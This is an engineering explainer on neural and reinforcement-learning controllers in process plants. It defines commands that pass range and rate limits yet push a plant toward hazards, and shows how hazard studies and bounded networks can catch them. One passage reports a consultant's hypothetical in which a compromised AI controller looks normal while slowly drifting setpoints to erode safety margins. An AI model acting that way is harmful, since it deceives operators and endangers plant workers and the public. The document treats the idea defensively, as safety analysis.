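# Plausible but wrong outputs from neural process controllers

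## Where a neural controller sits in a process plant

Chemical plants, oil refineries and water works hold temperatures, pressures, levels and flows near chosen values while the feed, the weather and the equipment change. Automatic controllers do most of this work, and in some plants a neural network now does part of it. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes on examples until the outputs are useful. A neural controller is a trained neural network whose output sets, or helps to set, a valve position or a setpoint (the target value for a lower-level controller). Each value it sends to the plant is called a command.

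Some wrong commands are easy to stop because they fall outside the permitted range or change too fast. A plausible but wrong command passes these checks but, given the current state of the process, moves it toward a fire, a runaway reaction or unsafe water. The harm it can do depends on what stands between the network and the process, so this section first describes the plant's ordinary control equipment.

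### One control loop

*Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019) describes a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate from acetic acid, ethylene and oxygen. A sensor measures the pressure in a vaporiser. A controller compares the reading with the setpoint and adjusts a valve, which changes the pressure by letting in more or less fresh ethylene. The sensor then measures the new pressure, and the cycle repeats. The sensor, controller, valve and process together form a control loop. The gain is the size and direction of the pressure change for a given change in the valve. A controller that has the direction wrong will push the pressure away from its setpoint.

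The controller in this loop is of the commonest kind, proportional-integral-derivative (PID). If e is the error, meaning the gap between setpoint and measurement, a PID controller computes

u = a·e + b·∫e dt + c·de/dt

where u is the valve opening and engineers choose the constants a, b and c. The first term responds to the present error, the second to error that has piled up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. The formula contains no model of the plant, and Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control*, point out that PID control does not normally guarantee the best possible operation.

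The 2019 experiment placed a neural network above this loop. At each step, the network received seven sensor readings and sent the PID controller a new setpoint, which was meant to help the process recover from a change in ethylene feed pressure. The PID controller still moved the valve. A network can therefore steer a process without controlling the equipment directly, and a PID controller that is working correctly will still act on a bad setpoint.

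### The layers around the loop

In a large plant, hundreds of such loops run in a distributed control system (DCS), a network of computers that operators also use to monitor and run the plant. Many plants add a layer of advanced process control (APC) above the basic loops. Yokogawa (2022), a maker of control systems, describes APC as a mathematical model that predicts how the process will respond and sends setpoints to the PID loops in real time.

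The remaining layers act when something goes wrong. When a measurement crosses an alarm limit, the DCS alerts an operator, who has to work out the cause and respond in time. If the pressure in the vaporiser kept rising and reached a fixed trip limit, a safety instrumented system with its own sensors, logic and valves would shut the process down by cutting off the ethylene. The last layer is the relief valve, a mechanical device that opens under pressure and needs no computer. These layers all respond to the condition of the process and do not check the controller's commands, so they act only after a bad command has begun to take effect.

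Alarm and trip limits derive from the plant's safe operating limits, beyond which the plant is no longer known to be safe. These limits apply to pressures, temperatures, levels and compositions rather than valve positions, because a valve opening of 60% can be safe at one feed rate and dangerous at another. Engineers use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to find ways the plant could exceed them. A team takes the plant one section at a time and combines guide words such as "more", "no" or "reverse" with quantities such as flow, pressure or temperature. Each combination that makes physical sense is a "deviation" from the way the designers meant that section to run. For "more pressure" in the vaporiser, the team would list causes (the ethylene valve sticks open, the pressure sensor reads low, somebody enters a wrong setpoint), then the consequences and the existing safeguards, and would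 ask for changes where the safeguards look too weak. If a neural controller writes the setpoint, the team should list it as a possible cause too.

### What a neural network can do in a control system

Most of the roles for a neural network make sense only next to model predictive control (MPC), the usual method inside APC. An MPC controller holds a model of the process,

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, dₜ)

in which x is the state of the process (temperatures, concentrations), u the commands and d the disturbances. At each step the controller searches for the series of future commands that gives the lowest total cost over a fixed period, where cost might mean distance from the setpoint plus energy use. The search admits only commands and predicted states inside set limits. The controller sends the first command of the series, takes new measurements, and searches again. The weakness is the computing this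 takes. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, name highly nonlinear processes and uncertainty among the things that make the search hard.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out commands, usually on a simulator, and receives a reward or a cost after each one. Over many trials, it builds a policy, a function that takes the current state and returns a command, to minimize the expected total cost. According to *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), most of the computation happens offline, before the policy goes to the plant. A neural network policy takes a fraction of a second to run and outputs a valve position or a setpoint.

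An MPC controller tests its planned commands against the limits at every step, although only as well as its model allows. A neural policy is faster, but it reflects the limits only as far as training has built them in. In an interview for Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Karthik Gopalakrishnan of Yokogawa said that engineers using the company's product define boundaries for the controlled variables, and the program receives a penalty during training as it moves away from the desired outcome. More formal methods exist, but Bloor and colleagues note that a standard one satisfies constraints only on average, which they consider insufficient for most engineering systems.

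A network can also imitate an MPC controller. Engineers run the MPC search offline for thousands of process states, record the first command each time, and train a network to predict that command from the state. The network then replaces the search and sends commands directly, but nothing in the network enforces the limits that the search enforced. Bloor and colleagues describe a related approach, in which researchers inferred a policy for a crystallisation process from the behaviour of an expert MPC controller.

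Other networks influence commands without sending any. One may serve as the process model inside an optimiser, which tries candidate commands on the network and picks the one with the best predicted result. If the network's gain is wrong, the optimiser will pick the wrong command and predict a good result for it. Another network may use temperatures and flows to infer a measurement that no instrument takes continuously, such as a product's composition. The downstream controller treats this estimate like any sensor reading.

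One application can combine several of these functions. The trade magazine PTQ (2025) describes an example at the refiner Big West, where engineers working with the vendor Imubit calculated inferred measurements for a debutaniser, a column that separates light hydrocarbons from gasoline. They then built a process model and trained a reinforcement-learning controller on it through hundreds of thousands of simulations. The controller adjusts the heat supply and a reflux temperature through the existing control systems. According to the article, it increased throughput by 2%.

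### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The best-documented case of a learned policy moving valves in a chemical plant is at a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The project began in August 2020, when JSR owned the business, which became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Its liquid level has to stay steady to protect product quality, and operators also aim to use as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Changes in the weather upset this balance. ENEOS Materials told the trade magazine Control Global that PID and APC had not been able to maintain it, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes (*How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*).

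The controller that replaced them is probably not a neural network in the strict sense. Its algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, is a kernel method, which builds a function from measures of similarity between data points. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) presents a closely related algorithm based on kernel approximation, and *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, contrasts the product with deep learning. The controller still poses the same safety problem as a neural network, because it sends valve positions to a real column using a policy learned on a simulator.

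Yokogawa and JSR built the simulator from the plant's design information and, according to the later account, actual plant data. The algorithm learned its policy in the simulator. Engineers then ran the policy against past operating data to see what it would have done when problems occurred. They repeated the test with live data, checked stability and product quality, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with the policy's instructions. When the engineers found an action hard to explain or the energy benefit unclear, they trained the policy further.

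For the next six months, operators reviewed each recommended valve setting and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The policy got direct control only after this, and within rule-based limits. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." The plant's alarms, interlocks (logic that blocks an action unless set conditions hold) and other safety systems stayed active, and operators could switch the policy off at any time and return to normal DCS operation.

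The policy ran the column for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The companies report no manual takeover and no off-specification product. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's team recalls that operators telephoned during the run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They later grew comfortable with it. But an unfamiliar valve movement can be an improvement or a mistake, and operators cannot tell which from its unfamiliarity alone.

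The companies announced formal adoption in March 2023, after about a year of operation in which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control had used to maintain the liquid level. As evidence of robustness, the company says in the same announcement that one control model kept working after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. It later said, however, that a new version, revised with data from the first trial, started up after that shutdown in April 2022. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns, but the discrepancy weakens the claim that the policy tolerates changes to the plant.

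In 2026 Sakura reported more than four years of service without problems related to the model. Yokogawa sponsored that coverage, and all the performance figures come from the companies. The companies do not report how many times a rule-based limit altered a command, which would be more useful for judging how often the policy proposed something it should not have.

### Other plants in service

ENEOS Corporation runs a separate system at its Kawasaki refinery, developed with the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021) says the system uses past data, supplemented with simulated data, to predict future sensor values and the valve movements needed in response. It has run a butadiene extraction unit since January 2023, adjusting nine valves at once, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin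 Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023). A year later it began running a crude oil distillation unit with 930 sensors and 13 valves. In Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024), the partners claim better stability and efficiency than with manual operation.

Evonik Oxeno's advisory system, COMPAS, uses a dashboard to show operators the recommended way to run the plant, and the operators make the decision. The company uses it at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, where one task is separating 1-butene from other hydrocarbons. Evonik explained in November 2026 that engineers checked a physical simulation against operating data, then used it to generate more than a million operating scenarios, and trained AI models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second. Evonik reports about 6% less steam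 per unit of product and over 8.8% less CO₂ in the first applications. Human review is a real safeguard, but it adds little protection if an operator follows a plausible recommendation without checking it independently.

The largest deployment with published independent measurements is in wastewater. Veolia, the French water and waste company, uses a system from the start-up Purecontrol to manage aeration, the blowing of air into tanks so that bacteria can break down pollutants. *Green AI in Industry* (Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues, 2026) followed its roll-out across more than 200 French plants. Models, some of them neural networks, forecast quantities such as the incoming pollution load and the effect of rain. An optimiser then chooses when and how hard to aerate, and the system sends the resulting setpoints to each plant's existing automation, whose lower-level controllers carry them out.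 The paper estimates that full AI control cut electricity use by 5.4% over the first ten weeks, with no loss of effluent quality. Too little air is a more serious error than too much, because it can put the discharge outside its legal limits, whereas too much mainly wastes electricity. A plant can revert to its earlier form of control when the connection fails or staff fall behind with the manual samples that the models need.

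Chemical dosing is the next use for these controllers. The start-up RLCore launched a reinforcement-learning product in 2026 that can adjust dosing, pumps and blowers on top of a water utility's existing controls, with manual override. The savings its founders quoted in WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* come from simulation. Disinfection, where an underdose can leave pathogens alive, is at an earlier stage. Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning* reported in August 2026 that a Water Research Foundation project would test machine-learning control of chloramine disinfection at full scale in a water reclamation plant.

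## What makes a command plausible but wrong

A filling tank shows how a command can pass every fixed limit and still be wrong.

### A definition

Suppose a tank overflows when its level reaches 4 m. With the inlet valve 40% open, inflow equals outflow, and each percentage point above 40% adds 1 cm a minute to the rate at which the level rises. The controller may set the valve anywhere from 0 to 100% but may move it by at most 5 points a minute. The level is now 3.5 m, the valve is 55% open, and the controller opens it to 60% over the next minute.

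This command satisfies both limits, and a minute later the level is about 3.68 m, still below the rim. But returning the valve to 40% now takes four minutes, during which the level rises another 40 cm, so the tank will overflow whatever the controller does next. If the controller had started closing the valve at 3.5 m, the level would have peaked at about 3.73 m. The same move to 60% would have been harmless at a level of 2 m.

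To state this generally, let x be the state of the plant (including its valve positions), u the command, U the permitted range, r the rate limit and S the set of states inside the safe operating limits. A state is recoverable if it lies in S and some series of permitted commands can keep the plant in S from then on. Let R be the set of recoverable states. A command is plausible but wrong when

uₜ ∈ U, |uₜ − uₜ₋₁| ≤ r and xₜ ∈ R, but xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, dₜ) ∉ R

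where f is the behaviour of the plant and d stands for disturbances, as before. The definition covers a command that takes the plant straight out of S and also one that leaves it in S with no way to stay there. It excludes cases where the plant was already beyond recovery, since every command would then be wrong. If the plant also has a reasonableness check, which accepts a value that resembles recent or typical ones, the command must pass that too.

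Here x is the actual state of the plant, not the measured one. If a level sensor reads 2 m when the tank holds 3.5 m, opening the valve is a sensible response to the reading but still a wrong command. R also depends only on what the controller can do. A safety instrumented system with its own shut-off valve might still prevent the overflow.

Opening the valve to 60% is therefore wrong only because of the tank's state when the command is given. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in control systems, also defines unsafe commands by their context. According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), an unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. The analyst records its source, its type, the action, the context and the hazard. For the tank, the source is the controller and the type is "provided" (as opposed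 to missing, mistimed or applied for too long). The action is opening the valve to 60%, the context is a level of 3.5 m with the valve already at 55%, and the hazard is overflow.

### Coarse and subtle errors

Bondavalli and Simoncini's classification of wrong values, reported in Pumfrey's *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (1999), helps to explain why some wrong commands go undetected. They treated a computer system as a supplier of values to a recipient, and called a wrong value coarse if the recipient can detect the error and subtle if it cannot.

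Pumfrey built this distinction into Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), a variant of HAZOP for computer systems. A SHARD analyst applies guide words to each flow of information in a design. The first version had six classes of failure: omission, commission (an output when there should be none), early, late, coarse and subtle. For a numerical reading from a device, Pumfrey interpreted coarse as "out of range" and subtle as "incorrect in range". For a number sent to a device, Pumfrey listed "incorrect" under subtle and marked coarse as not applicable. That fits a simple valve, which moves to whatever position it receives.

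A British Aerospace team that tried the method on an avionics subsystem found the distinction between the guide words "coarse" and "subtle" hard to grasp. Its members were not always sure whether they were discussing an error that somebody could detect in principle or one that the proposed design would detect. In a later study of a computer-assisted braking system, Pumfrey and another researcher realised that omissions and late outputs can also be detectable or undetectable. The final version of SHARD replaced both guide words with one, "value", for all wrong values. For each deviation that could contribute to a hazard, the analyst asks whether any mechanism could detect it, and then whether the design contains a suitable one.

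The answer to the second question depends on what information the recipient has. A clamp receives only the number 60%. Since 60% is harmless at 2 m and dangerous at 3.5 m, the clamp must either accept both commands or reject both. A check that also receives the level and the current valve position can repeat the calculation above and reject only the dangerous command.

A check can reliably identify unsafe commands only if the measurements distinguish the conditions that make them unsafe. Suppose a reactor gives the same readings whether its cooling coils are clean or fouled, and a certain feed rate is safe only with clean coils. Any check that relies on those readings alone will either allow that feed rate when the coils are fouled or block it when they are clean.

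### Out-of-range, late and frozen outputs

Other bad outputs are easier to detect because the check needs no knowledge of the process. A valve command of 140% is wrong in every state of the plant, and a clamp stops it. A timer can detect a late output.

Frozen outputs are less clear-cut. In one communication scheme that Pumfrey describes, the sender overwrites a value in a shared store and the recipient reads it from there. If the sender stops, the recipient keeps reading the old value. That value is in range and does not change, so it passes the range and rate limits, but it becomes dangerous once the plant moves into a state that it does not suit. A time stamp on each value would expose this fault, but not a wrong command sent on time by a neural controller that is running normally.

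### Five forms of the error

A command can push the process in the wrong direction, an error known as gain inversion. In a fired heater, more fuel normally produces more heat. But if the burners are short of air, the extra fuel does not burn completely and can cool the flame. A controller that responds to a falling temperature with more fuel then lowers the temperature further and fills the firebox with unburnt gas, which may explode when air returns.

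A command can also change in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Suppose a waterworks needs 2 mg of chlorine per litre, and its dosing pump must run at 40% to supply this at a flow of 360 m³ an hour. When operators raise the flow to 540 m³ an hour, the pump needs to run at 60%, but the controller raises it only to 45%, and the dose falls to 1.5 mg per litre. A reasonableness check that compares each command with the last one would be more likely to flag the correct 60% than the wrong 45%, because 60% is a larger change.

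Some wrong commands would be right in another operating regime. Opening a steam main's supply valve to 50% may be routine when the main is hot. In a cold main, the steam condenses, and the same opening can drive slugs of water along the pipe hard enough to break it. Operators need to drain the line and warm it slowly, so reducing the valve opening is not enough. In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026) asks whether an action is valid for the current operating mode and whether the data behind it are fresh enough.

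Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, also argues that an AI system compromised by an attacker could appear to work normally while gradually moving setpoints. Each change would be plausible, but together they would reduce the plant's margin of safety. Koelemij reports no incidents or measurements to support this argument. The same kind of drift does not require an attacker. An optimiser rewarded for throughput might raise a reactor's temperature setpoint by 0.5°C a day, and after 30 days the reactor would be running 15°C hotter.

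A rate limit does little against gradual drift, because a limit of r per step allows a total change of N × r over N steps. Only the clamp bounds the drift, and it has to be wide enough for all normal operation. The definition above also handles drift poorly, because it counts only the step that takes the plant out of R as wrong, although the earlier steps used up most of the margin. A check for drift therefore has to track the remaining margin over many commands.

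Finally, commands can be acceptable individually but hazardous together, another possibility Koelemij raises. In the vinyl acetate plant described earlier, ethylene and oxygen circulate in the same gas loop, and the oxygen concentration must stay below the level at which the mixture can burn. A controller might safely raise the oxygen feed a little or cut the ethylene feed a little, but cross the limit by doing both. Separate clamps on the two valves allow every combination of values within their ranges, but the safe range for one valve usually depends on the other valve's position and the state of the plant. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of valves, and the controller on the butadiene unit at Kawasaki adjusts nine at once.

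### Looking for these commands in a hazard study

Published HAZOP guide words cover parts of this problem without naming it. BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the British edition of an international standard, gives seven basic guide words, including "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than", and four for timing and order. A team can apply them to individual signals in a control system, so "reverse" could lead it to a command in the wrong direction and "less" to the weak chlorine dose. But none of the words prompts the team to ask whether the wrong value would pass the plant's checks. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), which replaced that edition, lists no new guide words among its significant changes, which are clearer terminology and an improved case study.

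Outside the chemical industry, *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) applies the same words directly to the control signals of a dam's spillway gate, as well as to its sensor readings and actuator responses.

HAZOP is particularly weak at identifying hazards from combined and accumulated commands. BSI warns that the method examines parts of a system one at a time, so hazards caused by several parts acting together may need another technique, such as fault tree analysis. BSI also recommends periodic reviews to counteract "creeping change". IChemE's *effective revalidation of risk assessments delta hazop* describes a review that concentrates on such changes. A controller that alters a setpoint every few minutes could use up a safety margin long before the next review.

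*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP to systems that contain machine learning. The method, HILLS, has three levels: the whole system, the development of the model (collecting and labelling data, choosing training settings, deployment) and the model's internal layers. It adds the guide words "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (by an attacker) and "incapable" (for data that people cannot label). It also gives some existing guide words new meanings, such as "less" for too little data.

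For a neural controller, HILLS would be most useful for finding causes. A team that applied "less" to the training data might find that it contained hardly any cold starts, which could explain a steam command that suits only a hot main. HILLS is less help in recognising the bad command, because "wrong" covers both values that a limit would catch and values that it would pass. Qi and colleagues list range checks as one remedy for incomplete data cleaning, but a plausible but wrong command passes a range check by definition. Their case study covers an underwater vehicle's camera-based perception, so it provides no direct evidence about process control.

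None of these lists has a term for a plausible but wrong command. BSI allows a team to add guide words if it chooses them before the examination begins, but Pumfrey's trials suggest that a new column in the worksheet would work better. The British Aerospace team found that a detailed table of guide words hindered more than it helped, and concluded that the words serve mainly to start discussion. SHARD worksheets already have a column for detection and protection, and another could record why the existing safeguards would miss the deviation. For the chlorine pump, with a minimum safe dose of 1.8 mg per litre and a new command every 15 minutes, the entry might read as follows.

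| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deviation | "Less": the controller sets the pump to 45% when the flow requires 60% |
| Cause | The training data contain few periods of high flow |
| Consequence | The works underdoses the water for 15 minutes, and pathogens may survive |
| Existing safeguards | Clamp at 10% and 90%; maximum change of 20 points per command; low-chlorine alarm downstream |
| Why they miss it | The value is in range and only 5 points above the last one; the alarm sounds only after underdosed water reaches the analyser |
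| Added check | Divide the pump's chlorine delivery by the measured flow, and reject the command if the result is below 1.8 mg per litre |

The added check depends on the flow meter. If the meter sticks at 360 m³ an hour, the calculation gives 2.25 mg per litre and the command passes, so the team would need another row for the meter.

In the braking study, Pumfrey and the other researcher spent about 300 hours analysing 73 deviations in nine flows of data, and had to repeat much of the work as the design changed. Pumfrey concluded that each analysis must refer to one fixed version of the design. For a neural controller, engineers would therefore have to review the worksheet whenever they retrain the network.

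## How a neural network comes to give such commands

In the chlorine pump worksheet, a gap in the training data caused the weak dose. Plausible but wrong commands can also come from the network's output layer, a reversed gain, records made under feedback control, an inaccurate simulator, an incomplete reward or a missing measurement.

### Output layers that stay in range

Designers often build the permitted range into the last layer of a neural controller. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* describes the reason. The usual alternative is to penalise out-of-range outputs during training, and this distracts the training from making the process stable. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses the formula

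u = u_c + u_r · tanh(z)

where z is the number that the earlier layers compute, u_c is the middle of the range and u_r is half its width. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so u cannot leave the range. For a valve that opens from 0 to 100%, z = 0.2 gives about 60%, z = −0.2 gives about 40%, and z = 30 gives 100%.

This design prevents out-of-range commands, but it also makes some failures harder to detect. When an ordinary program fails, it may produce an opening of 3,000%, which a clamp would catch. When this network fails, z may be enormous, but the command is only to open the valve fully, which may be routine at the plant. A clamp set to the same range will never alter the network's commands, so a year without a clamp intervention is no evidence that they were right.

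Designers can build in the rate limit too. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated polymerisation reactor controlled by a network that outputs changes in the coolant temperature and in the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. The training code scales each change to a fixed maximum, and the feed stays between 0 and 2.5 kg an hour, so every error such a network makes will pass a range check and a rate limit.

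### A good fit with the wrong slope

Many control schemes use a network as a model of the process and calculate the command from it. The calculation requires the model's gain, which is the slope of its output with respect to the command. Training usually minimises the error in the output, but a small error does not guarantee the right slope.

Suppose a process follows y = 2u for commands between 0 and 1, and a trained model computes

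ŷ = 2u + 0.1 sin(50u)

The model's prediction is never wrong by more than 0.1, but its slope is 2 + 5 cos(50u), which ranges from −3 to 7. Wherever the slope is negative, a controller using the model to raise y will lower u, and the real y will fall.

In *The State Space Bounded Derivative Network Superceding the Application of Neural Networks* (2003), Turner and Guiver listed ten reasons to keep neural networks out of any control system that directly affects a plant. They worked for AspenTech, which sold a controller based on their alternative. They argued that networks recognise patterns, and that the slope of a typical trained network reflects where the training data lie rather than how the process behaves. They warned that gain inversion "will result in valves closing when they should be opening".

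A slope near zero causes a different problem. To change y by Δy, a controller that inverts its model computes Δu = Δy/g, where g is the model's gain, or slope. As g approaches zero, the calculated move grows without limit. Turner and Guiver regard regions of zero gain as intrinsic to neural networks and therefore impossible to remove by any training method.

With several commands, the calculation can fail even when every gain looks reasonable. Suppose two valves affect two temperatures. In each matrix below, the first row gives the effects of the two valves on the first temperature, and the second row gives their effects on the second.

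Plant: [1, 0.5; 0.5, 1]  Model: [1, 1; 1, 1.01]

Raising the first temperature by 1°C while leaving the second unchanged requires valve moves of +1.33 and −0.67 points. The two rows of the model's gain matrix are almost identical, so the valves appear to do nearly the same thing, and inverting the matrix gives moves of +101 and −100. Turner and Guiver call these correlated gains and point out that hard limits on the gains do not help. For instance, every gain in the model falls within limits of 0.5 and 1.5.

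A rate limit would stop an absurd move of 101 points, but the reduced command would be plausible but still wrong. If the limit cuts both moves to 5 points, the valves move by +5 and −5. In the real plant, the first temperature then rises by 2.5°C and the second falls by 2.5°C.

In the rest of the list, Turner and Guiver argued that networks are invalid outside their training data, need large amounts of data and expensive plant tests, and need retraining whenever the process changes. They also argued that engineers always have to suppress or bypass these networks to protect the plant. They wrote that nobody would install a valve that stuck at random and sometimes moved the wrong way, so nobody should accept software that does the same. Last, they asked why anyone would use an unsuitable technology at all.

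Much of this applies only to a network that serves as a model. A neural policy is not inverted, so a flat region makes it unresponsive rather than causing extreme commands. A policy can still have a reversed slope, for example if it reduces cooling as a reactor gets hotter.

### Bounding the slope

Turner and Guiver's alternative, the bounded derivative network, starts from the slope. Its slope is an ordinary tanh network, and its output is the integral of that network. With one input x, a simplified version is

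y = b + c·x + Σⱼ aⱼ · log cosh(wⱼx + vⱼ)

dy/dx = c + Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ · tanh(wⱼx + vⱼ)

where training sets the constants. Each tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the slope must lie between c − Σ|aⱼwⱼ| and c + Σ|aⱼwⱼ| for every possible input. The training program can calculate these two bounds from the constants and keep them inside limits that an engineer chooses. Turner and Guiver plot the function log cosh(x) + 1.1x, whose slope always lies between 0.1 and 2.1, so it can neither reverse nor vanish. Far from the data, the curve becomes a straight line.

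They reported a fit of 93% (R²) on industrial polypropylene data and more than 30 polymer applications worldwide. They also claimed that the network is always invertible. With one command and one output, a positive lower bound on the gain guarantees this. But their published bounds apply to each gain separately, and the two-valve model above could satisfy such bounds while being almost impossible to invert. Engineers would need tighter bounds, such as at least 0.8 for each valve's effect on its own temperature and at most 0.6 for its effect on the other.

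Other engineers had tried to correct the slope of ordinary networks, as in Hartman's *Training Feedforward Neural Networks with Gain Constraints* (2000). A patent, *Method and apparatus for training a system model with gain constraints*, describes training that minimises a combination of the error on the data and a penalty for gains outside the user's bounds. A related filing with a similar title treats the bounds as constraints on the optimisation.

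Turner and Guiver objected that Hartman's method checks the gain at only a tiny sample of possible inputs. The sine example supports their objection. Its slope repeats every 0.126 units, so checks at that spacing could all land where the slope is positive. Even a grid of ten values for each of ten inputs would need ten billion checks.

Suppliers also added protection at run time. A 1999 patent by Martin and colleagues, from the rival supplier Pavilion Technologies, blended the network with a second model that took over outside the training data, and put hard limits on the gain. Turner and Guiver took the need for this protection as evidence against the network. That argument is weak because process plants routinely add protection around equipment that can fail, and a hard limit does stop a single gain from reversing. It does not, however, answer their point about correlated gains. Turner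 and Guiver reported no accidents and no measurements of how often gains reverse in service. *Automated product grade transitions, exposing the inherent and latent dangers* (Turner, 2007) restated their argument, applying it to changes from one product grade to another, when a plant moves away from its usual conditions.

Newer designs can guarantee the direction of the gain for every input. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) uses networks that replace each weight with its absolute value. If the activation functions never decrease, the slope is a sum of products of non-negative numbers, so the output cannot fall when an input rises. The survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) describes monotone networks that control voltage and frequency in power systems, where this structure helps guarantee stability.

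The guarantee is weaker than Turner and Guiver's, because a monotone network can still have a slope of zero. It also covers only the direction of a response, so a monotone dosing controller could still raise the chlorine pump to 45% when the flow requires 60%. The engineer also has to know the right direction in advance, which for some processes depends on the operating conditions.

### Processes whose gain changes sign

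Waterworks add coagulants, usually aluminium or iron salts, to make fine particles clump so that they settle or a filter can catch them. The particles repel one another because they carry negative charges. According to University of Washington teaching material, the coagulant ideally brings the charge close to zero. Adding more than that can make the particles positive, so they repel one another again.

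Operators find the best coagulant dose with a jar test, treating beakers of the same water with different doses. According to MANN+HUMMEL's *Troubleshooting Jar Testing Procedure*, a filter manufacturer's guide, too little coagulant leaves the water cloudy, and too much produces fluffy clumps that settle badly. The dose above which results worsen varies with the water. At higher doses and pH, solid metal hydroxide can form and sweep particles out of the water, so an excess does not always make it cloudier.

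Suppose the turbidity (cloudiness) after settling is

T = 1 + 0.02(D − D*)²

where D is the dose in mg per litre and D* is the best dose. During a wet season D* is 30, the works doses between 15 and 28, and the network learns from these records that more coagulant means clearer water. Then the river clears and D* falls to 20 while the dose is still 26. Turbidity is now 1.72 units. The controller responds by raising the dose to 28, turbidity climbs to 2.28, and the controller raises the dose again. Every step is small and in range, and each makes the water worse.

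The Irish EPA warns in *Advice Note No. 15* (2014) that an overdose of metal salt also lowers the pH and carries dissolved metal through the filters into the supply. The agency treats excess aluminium as a sign that more serious contaminants may be getting through, though it does not consider the aluminium itself a health concern.

A monotone network would not help here, because a fixed rule such as "more coagulant, less turbidity" would be wrong on one side of the optimum dose. A better solution is to give the controller a measurement that keeps moving in the same direction as the dose increases. The EPA describes a detector for streaming current, a signal related to the charge on the particles. It normally samples the water two to five minutes after dosing. The controller can then add more coagulant if the charge is negative and less if it is positive, although pH and dissolved salts also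 affect the reading.

Neural networks can represent a turning point. In a dissertation, Alansari trained a deep network on laboratory tests with synthetic waters, and it predicted the limits of the region in which coagulation works. It also predicted how much turbidity 11 full-scale plants removed, to within 1.4%. The network in the river example failed because its records came from only one side of the optimum.

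### Records made under feedback

A network can learn the wrong direction of an effect even from records that cover every operating condition. Plants store years of measurements in a database called a historian, most of them collected while controllers were running. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022) repeats an example from the control engineer John MacGregor. Returning more liquid, called reflux, to the top of a distillation column makes the top product purer. But whenever purity falls, the controller or an operator raises the reflux, so high reflux goes with low purity in the records.

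A small calculation shows how complete the reversal can be. Let u be the change in reflux from its normal value, in m³ an hour, y the change in purity, in tenths of a percentage point, and d the effect of changes in the feed. Suppose that

y = 0.5u + d  (the column)

u = −4y  (the controller)

Solving the two equations gives y = d/3 and u = −4d/3. Three different feeds would leave these records:

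| Feed effect d | Reflux change u | Purity change y |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | +4 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +3 | −4 | +1 |

A regression of purity on reflux fits these points perfectly, with a slope of −0.25, but the column's true gain is +0.5. The slope is −0.25 because the controller's gain is 4, and it would be the same whatever the column's gain. If an optimiser used this model to raise purity by 1, it would cut the reflux by 4, and purity would fall by 2.

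More records of the same kind do not help, but deliberate test moves do. Suppose engineers add random changes to the reflux, independent of the feed, with variance R, and the feed effect has variance F. The regression slope becomes

(0.5R − 4F) / (R + 16F)

This is negative until R exceeds 8F. At R = 100F it is about 0.40, which has the correct sign but is still below the true gain. Tests this large disturb production, so plants have a reason to rely on ordinary records instead.

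Real columns respond with a delay, which can help to separate cause from correction but does not remove the problem. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) explains that a model fitted directly to feedback data can miss the true plant, even with infinite data, if the noise assumptions are wrong. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) traces this to noise that reaches both the measured output and, through the controller, the input. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives a simple example in which engineers can determine the parameters with the controller off, but not with it on unless they know its gain.

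The reversal affects networks that predict purity from reflux. A network that imitates the controller instead predicts reflux from purity, and it learns u = −4y from the table, which is the right response. Siang and colleagues advise engineers to check in the historian whether each loop was in automatic or manual, and to run step tests if the records are not informative enough.

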